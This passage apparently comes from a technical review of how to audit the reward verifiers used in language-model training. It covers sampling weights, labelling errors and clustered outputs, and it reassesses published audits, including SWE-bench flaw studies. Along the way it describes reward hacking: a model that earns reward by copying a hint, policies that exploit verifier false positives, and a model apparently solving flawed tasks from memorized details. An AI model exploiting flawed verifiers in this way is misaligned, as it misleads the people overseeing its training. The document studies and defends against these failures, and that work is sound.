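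Simulations by Dobi and colleagues also show how large weights arise. Making the probability of drawing an item proportional to its risk score as well as its views narrowed the interval by about 46%. Using the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because the few violations with low scores then had enormous weights. They recommend favoring high scores only as much as is needed to find enough violations.

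Some auditors cap the weights, replacing every weight above a limit with the limit itself. In the example, a cap makes the estimate steadier but pushes it upwards:

| Largest weight allowed | Estimated recall at average counts | Margin from sampling | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 67.8% | 11.0 points | 5.6 points |
| 200 | 70.3% | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 71.5% | 7.0 | 5.1 |

The cap of 200 gives a slightly smaller total error here, but only because the unflagged stratum contains few correct outputs. If the second checker tended to miss the same correct outputs as the grader, and left 1,400 of them unflagged instead of 400, the cap would put estimated recall at about 77% when true recall was still 67.8%. The calculated margin doesn't include this bias. Capping the weights of rejected outputs always makes the grader look better, so an auditor who wants to know how many correct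 outputs the grader rejects should leave those weights uncapped.

Merging the flagged and unflagged strata before sampling causes no bias, but the margin returns to 17.4 points. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro merged only very small strata, combining each with the stratum whose scores were most similar. Merging after sampling biases the estimate if the auditor treats the 300 labeled rejected outputs as one random sample. The audit sampled flagged outputs at about seven times the rate of unflagged ones, so about 26 of the 300 would be correct, and estimated recall would be 33%.

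A better remedy is to split the large stratum. *Mitigating the effects of omission errors on area and area change estimates* (Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues, 2020) proposes ways to do this when measuring deforestation from satellite maps, where the same problem arises. A few cleared sites in the large stratum mapped as stable forest can make the estimate so uncertain that a country can't prove that deforestation has fallen, and so can't collect the payments that depend on it.

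In the example, the checker's confidence levels could split the unflagged outputs into a stratum of 10,000 with 300 correct and a stratum of 80,000 with 100 correct. With Neyman allocation, the margin for recall falls from 11.0 points to 9.1. The largest weight rises to about 645, but it applies to a stratum with only 100 correct outputs instead of 400.

### Mistakes in the gold labels

The first pool has 93,100 rejected outputs that really are incorrect. If labellers mark 1% of these as correct, the audit will on average count 931 extra wrong rejections. Estimated recall then falls from 67.8% to 4,000/(4,000 + 1,900 + 931), or about 59%. The effect is large because the pool has 49 correctly rejected outputs for every wrongly rejected one, so a 1% labelling error raises the count of wrong rejections by almost half.

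Failing to recognise correct outputs does much less harm. If labellers miss 10% of the correct outputs that the grader rejected, estimated recall rises by only about two points. If they also miss 10% of the correct outputs it accepted, the two effects on recall cancel, but estimated precision falls from 80% to 72%.

In the late-training pool, correct acceptances are the large group, so the dangerous mistake is labelling a correct output wrong. If labellers do this 1% of the time, the estimated false-positive rate rises from 43% to 53%. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) finds the same reversal in simulations of medical diagnosis. Reference labels that wrongly report a rare disease make a diagnostic model's sensitivity look too low, while labels that miss a common disease distort its specificity.

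An auditor who knows the labellers' error rates can use the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct for them, with the labellers in place of the judge. In the example, this brings the estimate of correct rejections from 2,831 back to 1,900. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives a general version of the correction, which mainly requires that the labellers' mistakes be unrelated to the grader's among outputs with the same true status. Small errors in the assumed rates still matter. If the auditor assumes that labellers call 0.5% of incorrect outputs correct but the true rate is 1%, corrected recall is still only 63%. Measuring a 1% error rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 outputs known to be incorrect, far more than a small audit can include.

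Labellers' error rates may also differ between strata. Dobi and colleagues, who use a language model for most of their labels, estimate its error rates from a human-checked subsample drawn with the same probabilities as the main sample. Test cases chosen for convenience could give the wrong rates if the model makes more mistakes on items with large weights. Before accepting a suspicious result, they also send the violations that affect it most to experts.

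#### Double labelling

A small audit can do something similar by having a second person check every rejected output labelled correct. In a random sample of 300 rejections, the first labeller would call about nine outputs correct, three of them by mistake, so the second person would have few to check. If the two people make mistakes independently, both would be wrong about only one incorrect output in 10,000, and these remaining mistakes would lower estimated recall by a tenth of a percentage point.

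People don't always make mistakes independently. If the second person repeats half of the first person's mistakes, estimated recall is still about 63%. In *The effects of imperfect reference data on remote sensing-assisted estimators*, McRoberts, Stehman and colleagues (2018) simulated correlated mistakes among people who classify aerial photographs as forest or not. In one case, the true share of forest was 82%, the stratum mapped as forest covered 90% of the area, and each person was right 90% of the time. The average estimate was 75.5% with one person. With the majority vote of seven people, it was 81.9% if their errors were independent, but only 77.2% if the correlation between their errors was 0.75.

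McRoberts and colleagues also report that ignoring labelling error makes the usual standard errors too small, by a factor of about 1.4 in the simulations and up to 2.3 with real photographs. Those factors are probably exaggerated, because the one in the simulations stays at 1.4 even when using seven independent labellers removes nearly all the labelling error. The method apparently counts ordinary sampling variation twice. The evidence for bias is stronger than the evidence about standard errors.

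Agreement between labellers is weak evidence that they are right. In Xin (2026), *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, two people labelled the same 200 mathematical answers and agreed on every one. Xin points out that they could still share a bias and recommends a blinded repeat. Perfect agreement on 200 answers is also compatible with a disagreement rate of up to 1.5%, and in the first pool a 1% error rate is enough to lower recall by nine points.

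The second check should follow a rule written in advance and cover every apparent find, not only those that count against the grader. Rechecking only the finds can remove false ones but can't recover any that the first labeller missed, so the auditor should also recheck a random sample of the outputs labelled incorrect.

#### Hiding the verdict

Labellers who can see the grader's verdict may defer to it in difficult cases. If they accept the grader's decision in a quarter of the cases where it is wrong, estimated precision in the first pool rises from 80% to 85% and estimated recall from 68% to 75%. Double labelling doesn't help if both labellers see the verdict.

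The auditor should therefore hide the grader's verdict, score and any explanation from the labellers. The auditor should also mix accepted and rejected outputs in random order, because a batch of only rejections reveals the verdict. A written rule for borderline cases, such as an answer of 45° when the key has π/4, gives labellers something other than the grader to rely on.

*Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) used a blinded check to test a language model that decided whether medical text revealed a sensitive diagnosis. A person labelled 300 passages without seeing the model's verdicts and disagreed with 19 of its 51 positive verdicts. Of those 19, 15 relied only on symptoms. The same model had also produced the study's reference labels, so a person reviewed the 186 positive reference labels that relied only on symptoms and reversed 118 of them.

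### Several outputs from the same prompt

Labelling all eight attempts at a prompt saves reading time, but the attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Survey statisticians measure the cost with the design effect, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. For groups of m outputs whose errors have a correlation of ρ,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

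The within-prompt correlation of 0.53 mentioned earlier comes from Xin, who measured it in 24,998 groups of eight answers from a small model, with a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.56. GRPO, the training method in the paper's title, scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. With that correlation, the same 400 labels can be worth very different amounts:

| Attempts labelled per prompt | Prompts | Design effect | Equivalent independent labels |
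|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1.00 | 400 |
| 2 | 200 | 1.53 | 261 |
| 4 | 100 | 2.59 | 154 |
| 8 | 50 | 4.71 | 85 |

In the uniform audit, the margin for the grader's overall accuracy was 1.6 points. If the audit sampled 50 whole groups instead, the margin would be about 3.6 points. The estimate would still be right on average, but an auditor who used the formula for independent labels would report less than half the true margin.

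The design effect is the same whether the correlation comes from shared difficulty or from the verifier. A bigger concern is that the correlation of 0.53 may not apply to a particular audit. It was close to zero for answers with written units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. Xin also calculated it from verdicts and answer keys, not human labels, and correctness among rejected outputs may have a different correlation from errors in the whole pool. Still, 0.53 is a reasonable planning value until the auditor has labels for the actual grader's outputs.

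The simplest remedy is to draw prompts first, then one attempt at each, which changes the weights. Suppose 12,000 prompts have at least one rejected attempt, and the auditor draws 300 of them, or one in 40. If the auditor then picks one rejected attempt per prompt at random, an attempt at a prompt with eight rejections has a 1-in-320 chance of selection and a weight of 320. If a prompt has only one rejection, the weight is 40. Equal weights would give prompts with few rejections too much influence and bias the estimate.

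A simple random sample of outputs works almost as well in a large pool. In a sample of 300 of the first pool's 95,000 rejected outputs, only about three pairs of outputs would share a prompt. The usual margin of error is correct for that pool, however similar the attempts are. But if the whole pool came from only 50 prompts, the sample would provide little evidence of how the grader performs on new ones.

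Clusters can still be worthwhile if they save enough work. Olofsson (2025), in *Accuracy and Area Estimation*, gives the example of surveys that buy expensive satellite images for a few large areas and examine many points in each. If understanding a prompt takes c₁ minutes and checking each attempt takes another c₂, the best number of attempts per prompt is about

√[(c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

With ten minutes for the prompt, two minutes for each attempt and a correlation of 0.53, the best number of attempts to label per prompt is about two, so labelling all eight would rarely be worth the time.

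### Outputs missing from the pool

A weighted sample can represent only outputs that had some chance of being selected. Training systems often discard outputs before saving them, so the saved pool may not match what the grader scored.

Some systems drop every group in which all the answers received the same reward, because such a group gives no learning signal. Gupta and Joshi give the widely used training method DAPO as an example. In Xin's data, about two thirds of the groups had identical rewards under each of the four verifiers, so this filter would drop them. Suppose half of the first pool's 1,900 wrong rejections came from prompts where every attempt was rejected, and the filter removed them but kept all the correct acceptances. Recall would then appear to be 81% instead of 68%.

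An auditor can leave these groups out of the pool when estimating the error rate of the rewards that affected an update, but needs to include them when checking whether the grader is rejecting correct answers and so wasting prompts.

The same distinction applies to truncated answers, which stop at the length limit. Gupta and Joshi explain that some systems penalise them and others exclude them from the update. If they received a reward that affected training, they belong in both pools. Suppose a pool leaves out 2,000 truncated rejections. If 2% of them are correct, including them lowers recall by less than half a point, but if half are correct, it lowers recall to 58%. The auditor can make them a separate stratum and label a small random sample to estimate how many are correct.

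Removing duplicates changes the question from how often the grader makes mistakes to how many different mistakes it makes. Suppose 800 of the first pool's 1,000 wrong acceptances are copies of one meaningless answer to the same prompt. If all the other outputs are distinct, keeping only one of these copies leaves 201 wrong acceptances and raises precision from 80% to 95%. The policy received a reward for all 800, so the audit should count them all. The auditor can still save work by labelling one copy and recording the number of copies.

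Outputs can also drop out because the second checker gave them no score. Dobi and colleagues give such items a typical score, such as the median for the day, and add a small constant to every item's drawing weight so that every item can be drawn. Before sampling, the auditor should compare the number of accepted and rejected outputs in the pool with the number of rewards in the training log, and explain any difference, even if the missing outputs turn out not to matter.

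### Decisions made after seeing the labels

Suppose a team will use a grader only if its estimated recall is at least 70%. Its true recall is 67.8%, so it should fail. In the design with 217 unflagged labels, if the other counts are at their averages, the grader passes only when the auditor finds no correct outputs among those 217. The chance of that is 38%. If the team draws a new sample after a failure and keeps the better result, the chance of passing rises to 62%. With up to three samples, it is 76%. Each sample is random and correctly weighted, but keeping the best result biases the reported recall upward.

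Stopping early has a similar effect. After labeling 50 unflagged items, there is an 80% chance that the auditor has found nothing, and in that case estimated recall is about 73%. A team that stops as soon as the estimate passes 70% would usually stop there. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own document searches have a perverse incentive to take small samples, because a small sample is less likely to include a document they missed.

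The auditor should fix the sample size before looking at the results. If a second sample is necessary, the final estimate should combine both samples, regardless of which looks better. An auditor who expects to check progress repeatedly needs confidence intervals that allow for this.

An audit can overstate its precision or a grader's accuracy if it uses the same labels to choose the strata or grader and to produce the final estimate. If an auditor tries many ways of dividing the outputs and keeps the one with the smallest calculated variance, part of the apparent gain will be luck. The same is true of picking the grader with the best score. If five graders are each right 90% of the time, their errors are unrelated, and the auditor tests them on 100 labels, the best score will average about 93.5%.

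Xin's paper acknowledges two choices made after looking at the data. It describes a system that chooses a verifier for each type of answer and reports an accuracy of 97.1% on the 55.6% of labelled answers that the system covers. This figure is probably too high because the same labels were used to choose the verifiers and to measure the accuracy. After seeing one estimate rise from 0.0 with 29 groups to 0.66 with 243, Xin also decided to report correlations only for answer types with at least 100 groups. The minimum is sensible, but choosing it in advance would have been more convincing.

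Choosing strata after seeing the labels can bias the audit's estimate. An auditor can avoid this by basing the strata on verdicts, scores and earlier audits, which are all available before labelling. If the choice needs new labels, the auditor can use one random part of them to choose the strata and the rest to estimate the result. Patterns noticed later can still help in planning the next audit. For example, if the wrong rejections all have the same answer format, the auditor can make that format a stratum in the next sample.

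## What do published audits of reward verifiers show, given how they sampled?

Most published audits of verifiers label either only rejected outputs, which lets them estimate the false omission rate, or only accepted outputs, which lets them estimate precision. Neither sample alone is enough to estimate recall or the false-positive rate, but readers still often take the main reported figure as a description of the whole verifier.

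### Rejected answers and recall

Xu and colleagues had a seven-billion-parameter model answer each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times. They kept every answer in the required format that Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker, had rejected. Two language models then judged all 226,000 and agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. The audit therefore included rejected answers in the required format with probability 1 and accepted answers with probability 0.

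This design can estimate the false omission rate but not recall, because recall also depends on how many answers the verifier accepted. The table shows the recall that the same 38.5% would imply in pools of 100,000 answers, assuming 99% precision.

| Acceptance rate | Correct and accepted | Correct but rejected | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,950 | 36,575 | 12% |
| 20% | 19,800 | 30,800 | 39% |
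| 50% | 49,500 | 19,250 | 72% |
| 77% | 76,230 | 8,855 | 90% |
| 95% | 94,050 | 1,925 | 98% |

The fourth row is probably closest to the truth. Four answers to each of 250,000 problems make about a million, so if the verifier accepted everything outside the 226,000, its acceptance rate was about 77%. Some of the other answers must have lacked the required format, which would make the acceptance rate and recall somewhat lower. If 100,000 did, recall for the rest would be about 88%. The verifier therefore probably rejects about a tenth of correct answers, which is much less alarming than the 38.5% figure makes it seem.

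People checked the gold labels only for answers that both language models had called correct. They reviewed 200 of these and found one mistake. Nobody reviewed any of the other 139,000 answers, so the check shows that few of the reported errors are false, but not how many correct answers the two models missed. If they missed a tenth of the correct answers, the actual false omission rate would be about 43%.

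Xu and colleagues also report that, in training runs on 5,000 hard questions, the verifier wrongly rejected about 20% of outputs. By the end of training, 46.7% of questions had at least one wrong rejection with the first model they trained, and 50.5% with the second. That share can only rise as training continues. With eight attempts per question in each of 12 passes through the data, an independent error rate of 0.7% per attempt would be enough to affect nearly half the questions. The much higher rate of 20% therefore suggests that wrong rejections were concentrated on certain questions.

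The choice of questions probably raised these figures too. The researchers picked questions on which the verifier had accepted exactly one of four earlier answers. This excludes every question on which it had accepted all four, and favours those on which it tends to reject correct answers. The 20% figure describes this training set and is probably too high for the whole collection.

### An audit with labels on both sides

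Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, an earlier version of the study of rule-based verifiers described in the first section. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets, collected answers from four models, and had GPT-4o label 8,000 answers. Precision was above 99% and average recall was 86%. Because they chose which answers to label without regard to the verdict, both rates can be calculated directly from the counts within each dataset, without weights.

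The average recall of 86% combines datasets of different sizes that each contributed 1,000 questions, so it doesn't describe any particular training set. Recall for single datasets was as low as 78%. The estimates for single datasets are also less certain than the total of 8,000 suggests. If each model supplied a quarter of the answers, the 78% is based on at most 500 correct answers and has a margin of error of at least 3.6 points.

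Two people checked 200 of GPT-4o's labels. The agreement statistics in the paper imply that GPT-4o disagreed with them on about five, or 2.5%. That disagreement rate is low enough to support the finding that recall is well below precision, but too high to distinguish a precision of 99% from one of 99.9%.

The paper also contains a rough estimate of the false omission rate. Huang and colleagues tested language models as a second check on answers that one rule-based verifier had rejected, and compared them with random guessing. The precision of random guessing approximates the share of rejected answers that were correct, which is the false omission rate. That precision averaged 17%, less than half the false omission rate that Xu and colleagues found. Yet the same verifier's recall was about 92% on answers from two reasoning models, close to the roughly 90% implied for Prime Verifier. The two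 false omission rates differ mainly because the pools of answers contained different shares of wrong ones.

Sampling also affects how to read the results for the second check. The test included only answers that the rules had rejected, and the best language model accepted 86% of the correct answers among them. If the rules accept 92% of all correct answers and the model recovers 86% of the remaining 8%, the two together accept about 99%. Comparing 86% with 92% doesn't show that the model is the weaker part of the system, because the two figures cover different sets of answers.

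### Rechecking rejections during training

A one-off audit becomes outdated as the policy changes. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that the rule-based verifier rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model rechecks about 10% of rejections.

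If the choice of rejections is random, each one the small model overturns stands for ten. Suppose a training batch has 1,000 outputs in the proportions of the first pool, with 50 accepted and 950 rejected, 19 of them wrongly. The small model rechecks 95 and should overturn about 1.9, which gives an estimate of 19 wrong rejections. Dividing by the estimated number of correct outputs gives

false-negative rate = 19 / (50 + 19) = 27.5%,

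if every accepted output is correct. But only 40 of the 50 are correct, so the true rate is 19/59, or 32.2%. The recheck can't reveal this gap because it never examines an accepted output.

In a batch of 1,000 from the late-training pool, the verifier would accept 950 outputs and reject 50, half of them wrongly. The same calculation gives a false-negative rate of 2.6%, which is almost exactly right. But the verifier also accepts 43% of wrong outputs, a more serious problem that rechecking rejections would never reveal.

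The small model's mistakes have the same effect as human labelling errors. In the first pool, if the model wrongly overturns 1% of the correct rejections, the estimated false-negative rate rises from 27.5% to 36%. Single batches are also too small to be useful, because about 15% of them would contain no wrong rejections among the 95 rechecked. Averaging over many batches fixes that but makes the estimate slower to reflect changes in the policy.

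Cai and colleagues use the estimate in a "forward correction", which reweights the training update and needs only the false-negative rate. To see how that is possible, write e for the false-negative rate and f for the false-positive rate. One suitable choice gives each accepted output a weight of e and each rejected output a weight of −(1 − e). The average weights are then

correct output: (1 − e)e − e(1 − e) = 0,

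incorrect output: fe − (1 − f)(1 − e) = −(1 − e − f) = −J,

where J is Youden's index. As long as J is positive, the average update makes incorrect outputs less likely, and f affects only its size.

This argument assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is correct. If the verifier always accepts a particular wrong output, that output gets a weight of e every time, while correct outputs average zero, so training would favour the wrong output. Gupta and Joshi report that nobody has tested the correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger. They also cite an experiment with wrong answer keys based on the model's own mistakes, in which the forward correction failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

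The correction helped much more with the errors it was designed for. When artificial false negatives depended on answer format, the trained model scored 31.2 with the correction and 20.4 without it, while the gain with real verifiers was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

### Rewarded programs that fail stronger tests

Zhang audited a group of accepted outputs likely to contain many errors. In the training runs where the original tests decided the reward, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the extra tests. Failing an extra test doesn't prove that a program is wrong, because the test may be faulty, use an input that the task doesn't allow, expect an arbitrary convention or impose too short a time limit. Zhang classified all 2,821 programs by written rules that a person had approved, and found that 1,342 (47.57%) were wrong.

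That percentage counts every program once, so a task with 200 disputed programs has 200 times the influence of a task with one. Zhang also calculated the share for each task and averaged the results, which gave 80.8%. To see how the two can differ so much, suppose one task has 100 disputed programs, 20 of them wrong, and four other tasks have five each, all wrong. The share across all programs is 40/120, or 33%, while the average over tasks is 84%.

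Zhang's two figures differ because tasks with many disputed programs tended to have a lower share of wrong ones than tasks with few. The program-weighted figure measures how much of the disputed reward went to wrong code, and the task average describes a typical affected task. Zhang writes that every variant of the estimate is within two points of 47.57%, but the task average in the same table falls outside that range.

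Neither figure is a false-positive rate or one minus precision. Calculating a false-positive rate would require the number of incorrect programs that the original tests rejected. The paper gives the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests as 8.82% in one place and about 15% in another, so confirmed wrong code made up roughly 4% or 7% of rewarded programs, respectively. These estimates could be too low, because the audit didn't examine programs that passed both sets of tests.

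The 95% interval around 47.57% runs from 36.4% to 60.5%. The audit covered all of these programs, so it had no sampling error for them. The interval reflects how much the result might change with different tasks, and Zhang calculated it by resampling whole tasks. Treating the programs as independent would have given a margin of 1.8 points instead of about 12, so the design effect is more than 40.

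The classification rules affected the result almost as much. The first version gave 68.84%, a later one 59.91%, and the final one 47.57%. Each revision could only move programs out of the "really wrong" category, which protects against exaggerating the problem, but another revision might lower the figure again. Zhang had first planned to check only small samples, but in a blind review of 24 programs, eight verdicts depended on faults in the tests. A second check overturned the classification of six of 20 programs that the rules had labeled wrong. These failures led to the complete audit.

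#### Finding weak tests before training

Zhang's audit of 16 programs per task from the untrained model, described earlier, predicted without any human labels where false rewards would occur. It flagged 77 of the 250 training tasks as having weak tests. During training, 45.9% of rewarded programs on those tasks failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

The prediction rests on very few samples for some hard tasks, where only one to four of the 16 programs passed the original tests. Finding no failures among four passing programs is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 60%, and programs produced during training later showed that 74 tasks classed as clean in the first audit were not. The same extra tests also determine both the prediction and the outcome, so a faulty extra test raises both and makes the prediction look better than it would against human labels. The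 method is still a good way to choose strata because it requires only 4,000 generated programs.

### Random audits of accepted outputs

Moya and colleagues compare two possible worlds to prove that training records can't reveal accepted errors. In the first, every output that the verifier accepts is correct, while in the second, some are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both worlds, so training proceeds in the same way and leaves records with the same distribution. Any monitor that uses only the record therefore raises an alarm equally often in both. If it detects errors 90% of the time in the second world, it also gives a false alarm 90% of the time in the first.

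Even when we know that some accepted outputs are wrong, the same record can be consistent with different sets of errors. No method that uses only the record can therefore guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct outputs. The proof assumes that any accepted output could be wrong. A person who reads the outputs can do better by using knowledge the verifier lacks, which makes the reading an audit.

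Moya and colleagues then tested how much auditing is needed to correct training. They trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only the final digits were right, so copying the hint earned the reward. In the corrected runs, the system audited each accepted output independently with a fixed probability and used the errors it found to steer the model away from similar ones.

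| Training | Share of accepted outputs audited | Correct on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 2.2% |
| With correction | One quarter | 95.2% |
| With correction | All | 97.2% |

With ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of outputs, and almost everything it accepted was wrong. Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs gave nearly the same result as auditing all of them.

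The experiment was a favourable case for partial audits because errors were common. The model's preliminary training used equal numbers of correct answers and accepted errors. If half of 1,000 accepted outputs are wrong, auditing a quarter of them should find 125 errors, but if 1% are wrong, it should find only two or three. Auditing a quarter would also require 1,250 human labels in the first pool and 23,750 in the late-training pool.

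The method's guarantee assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct output. In that case, if accepted errors fall and the acceptance rate does not, more outputs must be correct. If the verifier does reject some correct outputs, the total share of correct outputs can fall while an audit of accepted outputs shows only improvement. For example, if accepted correct outputs rise from 40% to 45% of all outputs while rejected correct outputs fall from 20% to 10%, the total share drops from 60% to 55%. A rule-based mathematics verifier with a recall of 86% rejects 14% of correct outputs, so an auditor would need labels for rejected outputs as well.

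### Failed problems and passing patches

Two audits examined SWE-bench Verified results, one of passes and the other of failures. The benchmark contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects, and a model passes a problem if its code change, or patch, passes a set of tests.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 problems (59.4%). The tests for 49 of those problems required specific implementation details, the tests for 26 checked features that the description didn't mention, and the remaining seven problems had other faults.

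The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, because the other 362 had no chance of selection. The 82 flawed problems mean that at least 16.4% of the 500 are flawed. If every unexamined problem were flawed too, the share would be 88.8%. The true share is probably much closer to the minimum, because tests that reject correct patches make models fail, and selecting problems that models failed makes such tests more common in the sample. The same selection makes it hard to find tests that accept wrong patches, since models would pass those problems easily.

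OpenAI also reviewed problems rather than individual verdicts, so 59.4% is not a false omission rate. A flawed test may reject some correct patches and accept others. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently using memorized details of the original project in at least one case.

A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, used an automated pipeline to look for flaws in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports flaws in about 30% of all 731. The comparable figure from the earlier audit is the minimum of 16.4%, which is also a share of the whole benchmark. Comparing the 30% with 59.4% instead would make the newer benchmark look much better. Because the two reviews also used different methods, we can't tell from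 these audits which benchmark has fewer flaws.

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review all 265 passing patches that five models had written for 95 problems. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch into the project. The published counts and averages imply that they accepted about 37%. This figure is the grader's precision against a demanding gold label, because a maintainer may reject working code for its style.

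The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divides the models' results by 0.68, which raises 37% to 55%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction under the assumption that maintainers never approve a bad patch. If they approved 10% of bad patches, the corrected figure would be about 47%. The maintainers also knew that the patches had passed automated tests, which may have made them more willing to approve. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results describe coding agents from 2024 and 2025.

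METR's main analysis assumes that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. A small check supports this only weakly. Maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 problems and found one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. METR calls this a false-negative rate of 3.7%, but since all 31 patches had failed, it is closer to a false omission rate. Even if the 27 problems were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 0.1% to 19%.

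About 210 of the models' patches failed, and maintainers approved roughly 99 of the passing ones. Counting the maintainers' approval as correct, the tests' recall would be

| False omission rate | Acceptable patches among the failures | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Almost none | Nearly 100% |
| 3.7% | 8 | 93% |
| 19% | 40 | 71% |

METR's 3.7% and OpenAI's 59.4% are compatible because they measure different things. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and counted those whose tests or descriptions had serious flaws. METR counted problems where maintainers would accept a particular failing patch. Most failing patches may be wrong, even on problems with bad tests.

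### What a report must state

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol that would prevent several of these misreadings. Researchers would identify the verifier's version and settings. They would also measure its false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, which rules out one-sided audits and shows whether the rates have changed. They could report Youden's index with an interval instead of the two rates. They would also test the verifier with adversarial outputs, report the share of invalid responses, and publish the verdicts and code.

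But precision also depends on the share of outputs that are correct, so the two error rates are not enough to calculate it. A verifier with the first pool's recall of 67.8% and false-positive rate of 1.1% has a precision of 80% when 5.9% of outputs are correct, but 39% when only 1% are. Youden's index alone is even less informative, because very different pairs of error rates can give the same value. A reader also needs the details of the sample to work out a margin of error or combine the results with another audit.

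| What to report | In the protocol? | What it allows a reader to do |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier version and settings | Yes | Tell whether the results apply to another system |
| Both error rates, at the start and end of training | Yes | See changes during training |
| Numbers accepted and rejected in the pool | Not explicitly | Convert one rate into another |
| Labels and correct outputs in each stratum, with inclusion probabilities | No | Recalculate estimates and margins |
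| Number of prompts, and outputs labelled per prompt | No | Allow for similar outputs |
| Outputs left out of the pool | Partly, through the invalid-response rate | See which outputs the rates cover |
| Source and measured error of the gold labels | Partly, through audited answer keys | Judge small error rates |

Audits should report the numerator and denominator of every percentage. Zhang reports a "false-positive rate" of 15.30% for the original tests on samples from the untrained model. By the definition used for individual tasks, this means that among programs that passed the original tests, 15.30% failed the extra ones. Gupta and Joshi's description suggests a different rate: among programs that failed the extra tests, the share that had passed the original ones. Assuming that programs failing the original tests also failed the extra ones, this second rate would be about 13% if half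 of the sampled programs passed the original tests, and about 38% if 80% did.

Results from constructed answers, such as Xin's rewritten answer keys, need a separate label because they can't be used to calculate recall for a real pool, even with an acceptance count.

A simple audit can report its essential numbers in two sentences: "The verifier accepted 5,000 outputs and rejected 95,000. We labelled 100 randomly chosen accepted outputs and found 80 correct, and labelled 300 randomly chosen rejected outputs and found 6 correct." A reader can calculate precision, recall and the false-positive rate from these numbers, with a margin of error for each. An audit with more strata needs to report each stratum's size, how many of its outputs people labelled, and how many of those were correct.
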